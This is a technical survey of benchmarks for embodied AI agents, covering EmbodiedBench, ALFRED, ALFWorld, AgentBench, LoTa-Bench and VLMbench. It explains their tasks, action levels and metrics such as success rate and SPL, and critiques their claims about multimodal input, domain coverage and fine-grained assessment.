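# Gaps in Benchmarks for Embodied AI Agents: Multimodal Input, Domain Coverage and Fine-Grained Capability Assessment

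## What a benchmark for embodied agents consists of

An embodied agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it through a physical or simulated robot. Researchers now build many of these agents around multimodal models, which take text, images and sometimes other signals as input. Other agents use vision-language-action models, which learn from robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which consist of a shared set of tasks, the environments in which agents attempt them, and the rules for scoring the attempts.

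An embodied agent changes its surroundings as it works, so a benchmark for it needs more than a file of questions with an answer key. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers build these benchmarks. Its list of parts includes rooms, objects, physical rules, task templates, demonstrations, success conditions, evaluation scripts and the policy for releasing updates. Most benchmarks cover one domain, meaning a family of tasks with its own kind of environment and demands, such as household chores, navigation or manipulating objects with a robot arm. The main metric is usually the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task.

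Critics say that many benchmarks for embodied agents replace visual input with text, cover too narrow a range of tasks and reduce performance to one coarse score. Whether these criticisms are fair depends on what input the agent receives, which actions it may take and what counts as completing the task. These are easiest to see in a single attempt at one task.

### One episode in a simulated kitchen

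Suppose a simulated household robot gets the instruction "place a cold apple slice on the table". *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han et al., 2019) contains 25,743 instructions for household tasks in 120 simulated rooms, and one of its seven task types is cooling an object before putting it somewhere. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) adapts these tasks for multimodal models. An episode in *EmbodiedBench* is one attempt at one task, and it runs as follows.

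The harness, which is the software around the model, starts the episode by sending the model the instruction and a picture of the kitchen from the robot's viewpoint. It also sends a numbered list of every action available in that kitchen (between 171 and 298), the rules on when each action is valid, and several worked examples of other tasks. The model replies with a description of the picture, some reasoning, a plan in words and a list of action numbers. The harness passes the actions to the simulator.

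Yang and colleagues give models a worked example of the hot version of the apple task, which uses a microwave and takes 24 actions. Following the same pattern with a fridge takes 22, because a fridge doesn't need to be switched on or off. In that plan, the robot finds an apple, picks it up, carries it to the table, puts it down and fetches a knife. It slices the apple and puts the knife down, because it can hold only one thing at a time. Then it picks up a slice, goes to the fridge, opens the door, puts the slice in, closes the door, opens it again, takes the slice out and closes the door. Finally, it returns to the table and puts the slice down. The robot could save a few actions by slicing the apple where it finds it.

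After each action, the simulator reports in text whether the action worked and sometimes why it failed, for instance that the robot was already holding something. When an action fails, the harness drops the rest of the plan and asks the model for a new one. In a similar episode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had to slice a tomato, heat it and put it in the sink. Its first action was invalid. Its second plan held 20 actions, the most the prompt allowed, and all 20 worked. The model thus finished a 21-action episode after seeing only two pictures, which it described in the same words.

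An episode ends when the task is done or the agent has used up its step budget, the number of actions allowed, which is 30 for household tasks in EmbodiedBench. The harness also stops the episode after more than ten invalid actions, or when the model returns an empty plan because it wrongly treats the task as complete. A program called the success check decides the result from the state of the simulated kitchen. ALFRED has four conditions for a hot potato slice on the counter, and those for the cold apple slice take the same form: an apple is sliced, some slice is cold, some slice is on a table, and the same slice is both cold and on the table. The result doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did or on the rest of the kitchen, so an agent that leaves the fridge open and the knife on the floor still passes.

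### The agent's problem as a decision process

Yang and colleagues write this situation down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under incomplete information, with an instruction added. It is a tuple of seven items, $(S, A, \Omega, T, \mathcal{O}, L, \mathcal{R})$:

- $S$ is the set of states that the environment can be in. One state fixes where every apple and knife is, which things are hot, cold or in slices, and which doors are open. The agent has no direct access to it.
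- $A$ is the set of actions, such as the numbered list for the kitchen.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible images. The image at time $t$ is $I_t$.
- $T$ is the transition dynamics, which determine the state that follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state.
- $\mathcal{O}$ links each state to the image that the agent receives. An apple in a closed fridge belongs to the state and is missing from the image, hence "partially observable".
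- $L$ is the instruction.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, which depends on whether the state satisfies the instruction (written $s_t \models L$):

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \models L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid L, h_t)$, which assigns a probability to each action based on the instruction $L$ and the history $h_t = (a_0, I_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, I_t)$ of past actions and images. The agent aims to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r_\tau]$, the expected reward at the final step $\tau$. Because $r_\tau$ is either 1 or 0, this equals the probability of success, which the success rate on a benchmark estimates.

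The formal definition of the history $h_t$ includes only actions and images, but the harness also passes the simulator's text messages to the model. An agent might therefore make considerable progress by using these messages, and any claim that a benchmark tests vision has to account for this.

The definition also does not require the agent to recognise that it has finished, since it sets $\tau$ at the moment when the state satisfies the instruction (or when the budget runs out). Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, had advised against this for navigation. They recommended that the agent issue a special "done" action and that evaluators judge it at that point, because an agent can reach a goal by chance without recognising it.

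### High-level and low-level actions

The robot's actions with the apple were all high-level. An action such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge" stands for many movements that the simulator carries out automatically. A low-level action is a single movement command that a robot can execute directly, such as a step forward or a small shift and rotation of the gripper. Yang and colleagues formally define a high-level action as a sequence of low-level ones, $a^h = [a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n]$. To find a hand towel, for example, a robot must turn by some angle, scan for the towel and move towards it, perhaps several times.

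For a robot arm the standard low-level command has seven numbers:

$$a = [X, Y, Z, \text{Roll}, \text{Pitch}, \text{Yaw}, \text{Gripper}]$$

A command for a robot arm can be written as seven numbers. The first three give a change of position, the next three give a change of orientation, and the last opens or closes the gripper. EmbodiedBench divides each position axis into 100 bins and each angle into 120 bins of three degrees, so that language models don't have to handle long decimals. In the command [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1], the angle bins 10, 60 and 25 stand for 30, 180 and 75 degrees, and the final 1 means the gripper is open.

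The prompt includes a worked example in which five such commands put a star into a yellow container. The gripper moves to the star at [50, 42, 17] with its fingers open, closes them, rises, moves to a point above the container, and opens them again.

In EmbodiedBench's manipulation tasks, the numbers are target poses in the room, not displacements from the gripper's current position as in the definition. The model picks a handful of these poses, and a motion planner works out the arm's path between them. This is still far closer to controlling the robot directly than "pick up the star", but "low-level" covers a range, and a vision-language-action model that issues movements many times a second works at a lower level.

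What a score means depends on the level of the agent's actions. With high-level actions, the hard part is choosing the right steps in the right order. If "find an apple" takes the agent to the apple automatically, a wrong guess about where it lies has no effect. With low-level actions, the agent also has to get distances and angles right.

### Three ways to score

The success rate is the number of successful episodes divided by the number of episodes:

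$$SR = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If an agent succeeds in 32 of 50 episodes, its success rate is 64%. An episode in which the agent fetched, sliced and cooled an apple but ran out of actions on the way to the table scores zero, the same as an episode in which it made no progress.

Goal-condition success gives partial credit. Shridhar and colleagues define it as the share of required conditions that hold when the episode ends, averaged over episodes. For example, an agent might attempt the cold apple slice three times. On the first attempt, it meets all four conditions. On the second, it slices the apple and puts a slice on the table without cooling it, which meets two. On the third, it only slices the apple, which meets one. Its goal-condition success is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 58%, while its success rate is 33%.

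Success rate and the share of conditions met can rank closely matched models differently. In EmbodiedBench's household tasks adapted from ALFRED, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher success rate than Gemini 1.5 Pro (64.0% to 62.3%) but met a smaller share of the conditions (65.3% to 67.4%). These scores date from February 2025 and no longer show what current models can do.

A weakness of partial credit is that an agent can earn some of it by accident. Shridhar and colleagues trained a model that never received the instructions. In familiar rooms, it completed 0.2% of the test tasks but met 5.0% of the conditions, by handling objects it knew from training. Their best full model completed 4.0% of the tasks and met 9.4% of the conditions, so the model without instructions earned more than half as much partial credit.

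The third metric counts efficiency. Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, as the main measure for navigation:

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path that the agent took. An invented set of four episodes shows how it works:

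| Episode | Shortest path | Path taken | Success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5 m | yes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 m | 12 m | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 m | 10 m | yes | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 m | 4 m | no | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.3, which gives an SPL of 0.575, compared with a success rate of 0.75. ALFRED uses a similar weighting for household tasks. It multiplies either of its scores by the ratio of the expert demonstration's length to the number of actions the agent took, with the ratio capped at one. People who tried 100 ALFRED tasks had a success rate of 91.0%, or 85.8% after this weighting.

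SPL combines success and path efficiency in one number, so very different agents can get the same score. An agent that succeeds half the time by perfect routes has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes further problems, perhaps known only to specialists. An agent that crosses 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius scores zero, the same as one that never moved. Turning on the spot does not lower the score, since only distance counts. And because a long route leaves more room for small detours than a short one, SPL scores from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable.

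Researchers have nevertheless kept using SPL. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), a paper on finding objects in unfamiliar spaces, uses success rate and SPL as the standard metrics. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses SPL for 180 tasks in the game Minecraft, but both route lengths in the formula are approximate. A search algorithm finds the reference route on a simplified map, and the agent's route comes from position samples taken about once a second.

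### The comparison table of February 2025

In the paper that introduced EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues compared it with eleven earlier benchmarks. They argued that four of these, including ALFWorld and AgentBench, had no multimodal input, and that most of the others covered only one domain, usually household chores with high-level actions. They also found too few that measured separate capabilities. In their table, "fine-grained" means evaluation along several dimensions instead of one overall accuracy.

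The ALFRED paper and those of three other benchmarks in the table bear directly on how fair the marks are. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turned ALFRED tasks into text games. Zheng, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *VLMbench*, built instruction-following tasks for a robot arm at a table. Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024), in *GOAT-Bench*, had agents look for one object after another in scanned buildings. The remaining names are AgentBench and VisualAgentBench, which mix household tasks with games and the web; Behavior-1K, Language Rearrangement, Lota-Bench and Embodied Agent Interface, all for household tasks; and VLABench, for manipulation. The main columns are these:

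| Benchmark | Domain | Action level | Environments | Test tasks | Multimodal | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household | High | 1 | 274 | no | no |
| ALFRED | Household | High | 1 | 3,062 | yes | no |
| VLMbench | Manipulation | Low | 1 | 4,760 | yes | no |
| Behavior-1K | Household | High | 1 | 1,000 | yes | no |
| Language Rearrangement | Household | High | 1 | 1,000 | yes | yes |
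| GOAT-Bench | Navigation | Low | 1 | 3,919 | yes | no |
| AgentBench | Multi-domain | High | 8 | 1,091 | no | no |
| Lota-Bench | Household | High | 2 | 308 | no | no |
| VisualAgentBench | Multi-domain | High | 5 | 746 | yes | no |
| Embodied Agent Interface | Household | High | 2 | 438 | no | yes |
| VLABench | Manipulation | Low | 1 | 100 | yes | yes |
| EmbodiedBench | Multi-domain | High and low | 4 | 1,128 | yes | yes |

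By these marks, seven of the eleven earlier benchmarks use images, three are fine-grained and two are multi-domain, but none is all three. EmbodiedBench combines all three by design. Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on it for the first version of the paper and 24 by the time it came out at a conference in July 2025.

A table like this also makes a case for the new benchmark, whose creators choose the columns. Three years earlier, Zheng and colleagues published a similar table comparing VLMbench with eight rival benchmarks across five columns, and only VLMbench had a tick in every column. The marks therefore need checking, and several are open to dispute.

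ALFWorld's "no" under multimodal is the plainest case. Each of its text games has a rendered counterpart in ALFRED's simulator, and its authors tested their agent in both. The mark fits the text half of the benchmark and is wrong about the whole. (The apple slice would not be an ALFWorld task in either half, because its authors left out everything that involves slicing.)

"Mixed" would be a more accurate label for ALFRED's action level than "high" under EmbodiedBench's own definition. An ALFRED agent chooses among 13 actions. Some are low-level, such as moving ahead, rotating left or right and tilting the camera. Others, such as picking up or slicing an object, are high-level, although the agent must also mark the object's pixels in the image.

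The "no" marks under fine-grained are the most debatable. ALFRED scores eight kinds of sub-goal separately, and in familiar rooms its model's success rate, weighted by path length, was 88% for cooling, 32% for picking up objects and 25% for slicing. GOAT-Bench breaks down results by whether the goal was given as a category name, a description or a picture. VLMbench sorts its tasks into eight categories and varies colour, size, shape and relative position in a controlled way, which would let researchers break down results. The marks mean only that these benchmarks do not group test tasks by the mental ability each group is meant to stress, as EmbodiedBench does with its subsets for common sense, spatial awareness and other capabilities.

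The column of test tasks mixes units, so it can't be read as a ranking by size. ALFRED's 3,062 is the number of written instructions. Each demonstration has at least three instructions, so the number of distinct tasks is about a third of that. GOAT-Bench's 3,919 is the number of goals, and each episode contains five to ten of them.

Marking AgentBench and VisualAgentBench as multi-domain is generous, since part of their breadth comes from web tasks, in which the agent has no body. The table also leaves out EmbodiedEval, which came out at about the same time as EmbodiedBench and tests multimodal models on 328 tasks in navigation, object interaction, social interaction and question answering. Yang and colleagues mention EmbodiedEval in an appendix and object that it lacks low-level manipulation and capability subsets.

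If we accept every correction in the older benchmarks' favour, eight of the eleven use images and at least five are fine-grained, so two of the three complaints look overstated as descriptions of the field in early 2025. The claim that none of the eleven combined all three features still holds, because every benchmark that gains a feature from these corrections covers only one domain.

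## Household tasks described in text: ALFWorld and AgentBench

Yang and colleagues marked four benchmarks as having no multimodal input, and three of these take household tasks from ALFRED. ALFWorld turns ALFRED's rooms into text games. AgentBench uses ALFWorld as one of its eight environments, and LoTa-Bench has language models plan ALFRED tasks without seeing the room. (The fourth, Embodied Agent Interface, scores separate planning abilities.)

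### How an ALFRED room becomes a text game

To build ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues chose 2,685 combinations of task type, object, destination and room, such as heating a potato and putting it on the counter in one particular kitchen. A planning program then generated three demonstrations of each, with the agent and the objects starting in different places. This gave 8,055 demonstrations of about 50 actions each. People then watched a video of each demonstration and wrote down the goal and the steps.

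The planning program used a symbolic description of the room, listing each object's location and state, and rules about what each action changes. The agents under test got only camera images and the written instructions. None of the models that Shridhar and colleagues trained completed more than 0.5% of the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

ALFWorld, which Shridhar and colleagues released a year later, gives the agent part of that symbolic description in words. Its engine, TextWorld, is a tool for building text games. It stores the state of a room as a set of facts. For a player who stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the state is:

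$$s_t = \text{at}(\text{player}, \text{microwave}) \otimes \text{in}(\text{mug}, \text{microwave}) \otimes \text{closed}(\text{microwave}) \otimes \text{openable}(\text{microwave})$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the facts are true at the same time. If the player opens the microwave, the engine replaces "closed" with "open". A text generator then picks a sentence template that fits the last action and the new state, and fills in the names of the objects.

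The agent has eleven commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean, examine and inventory (which lists what the agent is carrying). Go to, heat, cool and clean each stand for a series of movements in the rendered room.

ALFWorld has six task types: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, looking at an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in its place. The goals also come from templates. ALFWorld omits ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, so the agent has to work out the steps itself.

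ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and two test sets. The 140 "seen" games take place in rooms from training, with the objects in new places. The 134 "unseen" games take place in new rooms with different layouts. Recent papers mostly report the score on these 134.

### A sample game

The following game is invented, but its replies follow ALFWorld's templates. The goal is "put a cool apple in diningtable", with the apple left whole.

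| Command | Reply | What the agent no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | You see a countertop 1, a diningtable 1, a fridge 1 and a sinkbasin 1. | Which places it can search |
| go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1 and a mug 1. | The name of each object there, and that none is an apple |
| go to sinkbasin 1 | On the sinkbasin 1, you see an apple 1. | That this object is an apple, and where it is |
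| take apple 1 from sinkbasin 1 | You pick up the apple 1 from the sinkbasin 1. | That the grasp worked |
| cool apple 1 with fridge 1 | Nothing happens. | That the action failed (but not why) |
| go to fridge 1 | The fridge 1 is closed. | The route, and the state of the door |
| cool apple 1 with fridge 1 | You cool the apple 1 with the fridge 1. | That the apple is now cold |
| put apple 1 in diningtable 1 | Nothing happens. | That the action failed |

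The agent still needs to walk to the table and repeat the last command there. It has twice acted without moving first, and both times a two-word reply was enough to show that something had gone wrong.

Chilling the apple takes one command in ALFWorld and six actions at the fridge in EmbodiedBench. In ALFRED, the agent must also find the apple in a camera image before picking it up. In the text version, the agent only has to decide where to look and in what order to do things.

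Many researchers make the game even easier by giving the agent a list of all the valid commands at every step. Shridhar and colleagues tried this in 2020 but gave it up because their agents quickly overfitted to the lists, learned little about how objects work, and completed none of the tasks when they moved to rendered rooms. Their final agent wrote its commands word by word.

### Training in text, acting in rendered rooms

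ALFWorld tests whether an agent can learn household routines in text and then carry them out in rendered rooms. Shridhar and colleagues built an agent for this, BUTLER, with three parts. A text module, trained to imitate a rule-based expert in the text games, chooses commands. An object detector turns each camera image into the kind of sentence the text game would produce. A controller converts each command into movements, using a ready-made map of the room.

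They also ran a version with perfect perception, in which the agent received the true list of visible objects and jumped straight to its destinations. The table gives the percentage success rates in unseen rooms. The agents in the first six rows each trained on one task type, and the agent in the last row trained on all six.

| Task type | Test games | Text game | Rendered room, perfect perception | Rendered room |
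|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object | 24 | 50 | 31 | 24 |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 39 | 12 | 0 |
| Clean and put | 31 | 74 | 41 | 22 |
| Heat and put | 23 | 83 | 60 | 16 |
| Cool and put | 21 | 91 | 27 | 19 |
| Put two objects | 17 | 65 | 29 | 8 |
| All types together | 134 | 35 | 26 | 10 |

In unseen rooms, the success rate of the agent trained on all tasks fell from 35% in text to 10% in the rendered simulator. The agent lost nine of those 25 points even with perfect perception. Shridhar and colleagues attribute part of this to physical size, because the text game lets a player put a large pot into a small microwave and the simulator doesn't. The agent lost the other 16 points when it had to rely on its own detector and navigation. In seen rooms its success rate fell from 40% to 19%, almost entirely because of the detector and navigation.

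The order of difficulty also changed between text and rendered rooms. In text, cooling was the easiest task, at 91%, and putting an object somewhere was among the hardest, at 50%. In rendered rooms, putting one object somewhere was the easiest. One likely reason is that a single command in the text game covers all the handling of the fridge. Text scores are therefore a poor guide to which chores would be hard for a robot.

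The experiment also produced the best argument for using text. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent in text and another in rendered rooms, for 50,000 episodes each, and tested both in rendered rooms with perfect perception. In unseen rooms, the text-trained agent succeeded 34.3% of the time and the other 23.1%. In seen rooms, the text-trained agent succeeded 27.1% of the time and the other 33.6%, which suggests that the agent trained on images had partly memorised its surroundings. Training in text was also about seven times faster. These results apply only if a separate system handles perception, since neither agent had to recognise anything.

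Finally, ALFWorld replaced the template goals with human-written ones, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that BUTLER had not seen in training. Its success rate in unseen rendered rooms fell from 10% to 3%. Current language models would have little trouble with words like "chill" or "rinse", so this weakness is specific to agents of that period.

### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares language models as agents across many kinds of work. Its eight environments run entirely in text because most models of the time could not process images, and Liu and colleagues saw multimodal simulators as an obstacle to testing them. Three environments involve code or data (an operating system, a database and a large knowledge graph). Two are websites, for shopping and general browsing. The last three, classed as games, are a card battle between teams of fish, a set of lateral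 thinking puzzles, and ALFWorld.

ALFWorld is the only AgentBench environment that puts the agent in a room with objects to handle, and it accounts for 50 of the 1,091 test tasks.

The environments use different metrics, and some are much harder than others. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a model's score in each environment, $s_e$, by the average score of the 27 models they tested, $\bar{s}_e$, and then take the mean:

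$$\text{Overall score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8}\frac{s_e}{\bar{s}_e}$$

In AgentBench, GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks. The average across models was 13.0%, so GPT-4's score for this environment was 78 / 13.0 = 6.0. Its mean score over all eight environments was 4.01, the highest of any model. The averages stay fixed for later models so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

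A model's overall score is a poor guide to its household score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 had similar overall scores, 2.32 and 2.49, but Claude 2 completed 54% of the household tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo made up for this with higher scores on the operating system and database tasks.

Liu and colleagues also found that, across all models, 64.1% of the household episodes ended because the model replied in the required format but gave a command that wasn't among the many the game allowed. Another 22.1% ended because the model ran out of turns. These results are from 2023, and the models are long out of date.

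### LoTa-Bench

AgentBench's household tasks describe to the model what is in front of it, while *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tests planning with even less information. Choi, Yoon and colleagues wanted to replace the human judges who had evaluated language models' plans in most earlier studies, because human evaluation was slow and expensive.

The model receives some worked examples, an instruction and a fixed set of skills, such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". For ALFRED there are 214 of them. At each step, the planner picks the skill that the language model considers most probable:

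$$s_t = \underset{s \in S}{\arg\max}\; p(s \mid i, s_0, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

Here $S$ is the set of skills, $i$ is the instruction and $s_0, \ldots, s_{t-1}$ are the skills chosen so far. Nothing in the formula depends on the room, and the model gets no picture or description of it. In the basic set-up, the model also gets no feedback on whether its last action worked.

The plan ends when the model chooses "done" or reaches the maximum length. The simulator carries out the skills, and a program compares the final state of the room with the goal conditions. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent knows where every object is, so "find an apple" always leads to the apple. They also left out ALFRED's tasks with two objects, because their planner could not tell one apple from another. For a second set of household tasks, in the VirtualHome simulator, they report the average share of subgoals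 that the plan achieves.

On a sample of 208 ALFRED tasks, GPT-3 succeeded 21.36% of the time. GPT-4 reached 40.38%, but in a modified set-up, because OpenAI did not offer the same kind of access to it. Both figures are now dated. LLaMA 2 13B, a 2023 model, scored 17.82% in rooms from the training set and 17.70% in new ones. The planner never sees the room, so an unfamiliar one should not lower its score.

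Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-3's 162 failures by cause. In 97 (60%), the model chose the wrong action or object, for example a pan when the instruction called for a pot. Another 21 came from the lack of vision, as when the model tried to take something out of a closed drawer, and 15 from poor understanding of physics. In 19 cases the instruction was unclear or wrong. This useful breakdown is possible because the planner has so few other ways to fail.

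They then told the model in words when an action had failed and why. LLaMA 2 70B improved from 45 successes to 50, but the 13B version fell from 44 to 37, perhaps because it was too weak to learn replanning from three examples.

### Whether ALFWorld still separates models

ALFWorld no longer separates the best systems. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports an average success rate of 98.7% on the 134 test tasks, against 98.3% for the earlier system WALL-E 2.0. The difference is less than one task, and the paper calls the benchmark saturated.

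Small models also score close to the maximum after training. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters reaches 96.1% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version reaches 90.1%. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, measured the smaller model at 3.0% without training.

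*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compares six models without special training on the games, using each to choose the agent's actions. They score between 38.8% and 64.2%. None exceeds 30.4% on heating tasks, although several exceed 90% on the simpler types of task.

It is less clear that such gaps reflect the models' ability. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B scores 20.1% with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and 65.7% with the paper's own method. On cooling tasks, its score rises from 0% to 95.2%. This suggests that the model was missing part of the procedure, which the surrounding software could supply.

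Papers also set different step limits. Chen and Chen allow 50 steps per game, while *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) allows only 20, so scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable. The limit matters because many agents fail by searching too slowly. *HarnessX* (2026) attributes 89% of its agents' ALFWorld failures to searching in a poor order or hitting the step limit.

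The clearest separation among the strongest current models comes from a test that mixes ALFWorld with ALFRED. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one attempt at each of 40 tasks from the two benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and OpenAI's Astra 29, while the three open-weight models completed between four and eight each. On half of the tasks, only one or two models succeeded. Huang and colleagues describe these tasks as visually grounded, so the result doesn't show that the text games alone would still separate the best models.

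### A script that solves every unseen game

Chen and Chen asked how much an agent has to read to succeed in ALFWorld. They wrote a script that uses no language model. It ranks the places in a room by how often the target object was in that kind of place in the training games. It visits them in that order, opens any that are closed, and checks only whether the target is there. When it finds the target, it runs a fixed sequence of actions for the task type.

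The script solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games. The rule-based expert that comes with ALFWorld solves only 90.3% of the unseen games, even though it has access to the room's hidden state.

A second version of the script, which ignored the descriptions and read only the list of valid commands, also solved every unseen game. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list only when the bowl is in that cabinet, so the list contains the one fact the script needs. When Chen and Chen added false "take" commands to the list at every stop, this version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that read the descriptions stayed at 100%.

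They then tested agents that other researchers had trained. The strongest was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a reinforcement learning method called GiGPO. Its results in the unseen games were as follows:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% |
| Every description emptied, true command list | 74.6% |
| Descriptions intact, false commands added to the list | 83.6% |
| Descriptions emptied and false commands added | 23.9% |
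| False hint about where the target is | 64.9% |

The agent can use either channel and needs neither in full. It also paid little attention to the results of its actions. When Chen and Chen made 30% of its manipulations fail silently, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. Its success rate was still 87.3%, because it usually noticed the problem later, when its next command was invalid.

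In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tested an agent that received no feedback, and it completed none of the rendered tasks. They concluded that an agent could not succeed by memorising sequences of actions. Their agent had no command list, which may explain much of the difference.

The trained agents had never seen empty descriptions or false commands before these tests, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on altered games to settle this, but have not yet done so. The script also depends on ALFWorld's regular placement of objects, and a benchmark with less predictable rooms would be harder to beat with such a script. Even so, removing the command list would not fix ALFWorld, because the first script never used it.

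### What text tests are good for

Text environments have strong practical advantages. TextWorld needs no graphics or physics engine and runs on ordinary processors. Chen and Chen's full test suite takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor. Text games are also easier to repeat exactly. Physics simulators can behave differently from one run to the next, as Shridhar and colleagues found when they compared experts for the two settings.

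Text also isolates planning from visual perception. If an agent in ALFWorld wrongly puts a warm apple on the table, the cause can't be that it mistook the apple for a tomato. LoTa-Bench's breakdown of failures depends on this separation. The transfer experiment adds some evidence that what an agent learns in text can be useful in a rendered room. However, one of the original reasons for AgentBench's text-only design has weakened, since the leading models now accept images.

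The argument against text benchmarks is that they remove much of what makes a household task hard for a robot. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that software can give an agent structured state and direct feedback, while open-ended physical interaction provides neither in full. ALFWorld provides both. The drop from 35% to 10% in the transfer experiment gives an idea of how much this mattered for one agent in 2020.

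Chen and Chen's script also weakens the case for describing tasks in text, because it undermines the claim that ALFWorld isolates planning. A high score shows that an agent can follow a good search order and six short routines, but not that it can adjust a plan when something unexpected happens. To show that, researchers would have to report scores from altered games alongside the normal ones, as Chen and Chen recommend.

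The criticism that benchmarks replace vision with text is therefore fair to ALFWorld's text games, AgentBench and LoTa-Bench when their scores are used as evidence about embodied agents. Adding camera images does not necessarily solve the problem. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven ALFRED tasks with images from the robot's viewpoint, but it also gives them a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres, so an agent can read an apple's name without recognising the apple in the image.

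## Benchmarks with camera images: VLMbench, GOAT-Bench and VisualAgentBench

VLMbench, GOAT-Bench and VisualAgentBench all give agents camera images, but differ greatly in how much the agents must work out from them. In VLMbench, a robot arm has to find the red cube on a table and grip it at a workable angle. In GOAT-Bench, a robot searches a building for one particular object, which may be specified only by a photograph. In the household part of VisualAgentBench, the software draws a numbered box around each relevant object, and the model replies with a command and a box number.

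### VLMbench: a robot arm at a table

Zheng and colleagues built VLMbench in CoppeliaSim, a physics simulator for robots. A seven-joint arm stands at a table with blocks, mugs, drawers or a small door. Five cameras (front, left, right, overhead and on the wrist) record colour and depth. The agent also receives the angles, speeds and torques of the joints and the position of the gripper. It outputs commands that move the gripper or the joints directly.

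Zheng and colleagues sort tasks by the movement they require and build every task from three kinds of step. In a "Control" step, the robot grasps or releases an object. In an "M1" step, it moves the object by any route to an end position that meets certain constraints. In an "M2" step, constraints apply along the whole route. The constraints limit where the object may be (anywhere in a space, on a plane, on a line, or at a fixed point or path) and how it may be turned.

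To drop a pencil into an upright pot, for example, the arm needs a Control step and then an M1 step. The pencil must end up on the vertical line through the opening and point along that line, but it may spin. Pouring water takes a Control step and two M2 steps: the arm carries the mug with its opening upwards, then tips it over the other mug while holding it in place. The eight task categories cover most of the range:

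| Task | Constraint applies to | Position | Orientation | Properties the instruction can mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | End | Free | Free | Colour, size, shape, relative position |
| Stack | End | Plane | One axis | Colour, size, shape, relative position |
| Drop a pencil | End | Line | One axis | Colour, size, relative position |
| Shape sorter | End | Fixed | Fixed | Colour, shape, relative position |
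| Pour water | Route | Free | One axis | Colour, size, relative position |
| Wipe the table | Route | Plane | One axis | Colour, size, shape, direction, relative position |
| Use a drawer | Route | Line | Follows position | Amount, open or close, level |
| Use a door | Route | Fixed curve | Follows position | Amount, open or close |

A program then works out which grips an object's shape allows, plans a path that obeys the constraints, and records the result as a demonstration. Two servers produced all 6,555 demonstrations within a day.

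VLMbench builds its instructions from sentence templates such as "Pick up [object] and place it into [container]". In a colour task, the table holds two objects of the same shape and two matching containers. The colours in the instruction are the only reliable way to choose between them, because size and position vary at random. The drawer template has three gaps (fully or slightly, open or close, and top, middle or bottom), which makes 12 instructions. The main instructions leave out the movement constraints. For example, an agent pouring from the green mug into the red one must keep the green mug upright on the way, but only the step-by-step instructions include this requirement.

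Success usually depends on whether the right object has entered an invisible detection box or on how far a joint has turned. For pouring, more than half of 50 small particles must land in the target mug. Because these checks test only the outcome, an agent can break a movement constraint and still pass. Zheng and colleagues found cases in which the agent completed a drawer task without grasping the handle, which makes sense for closing a drawer, since pushing it is enough.

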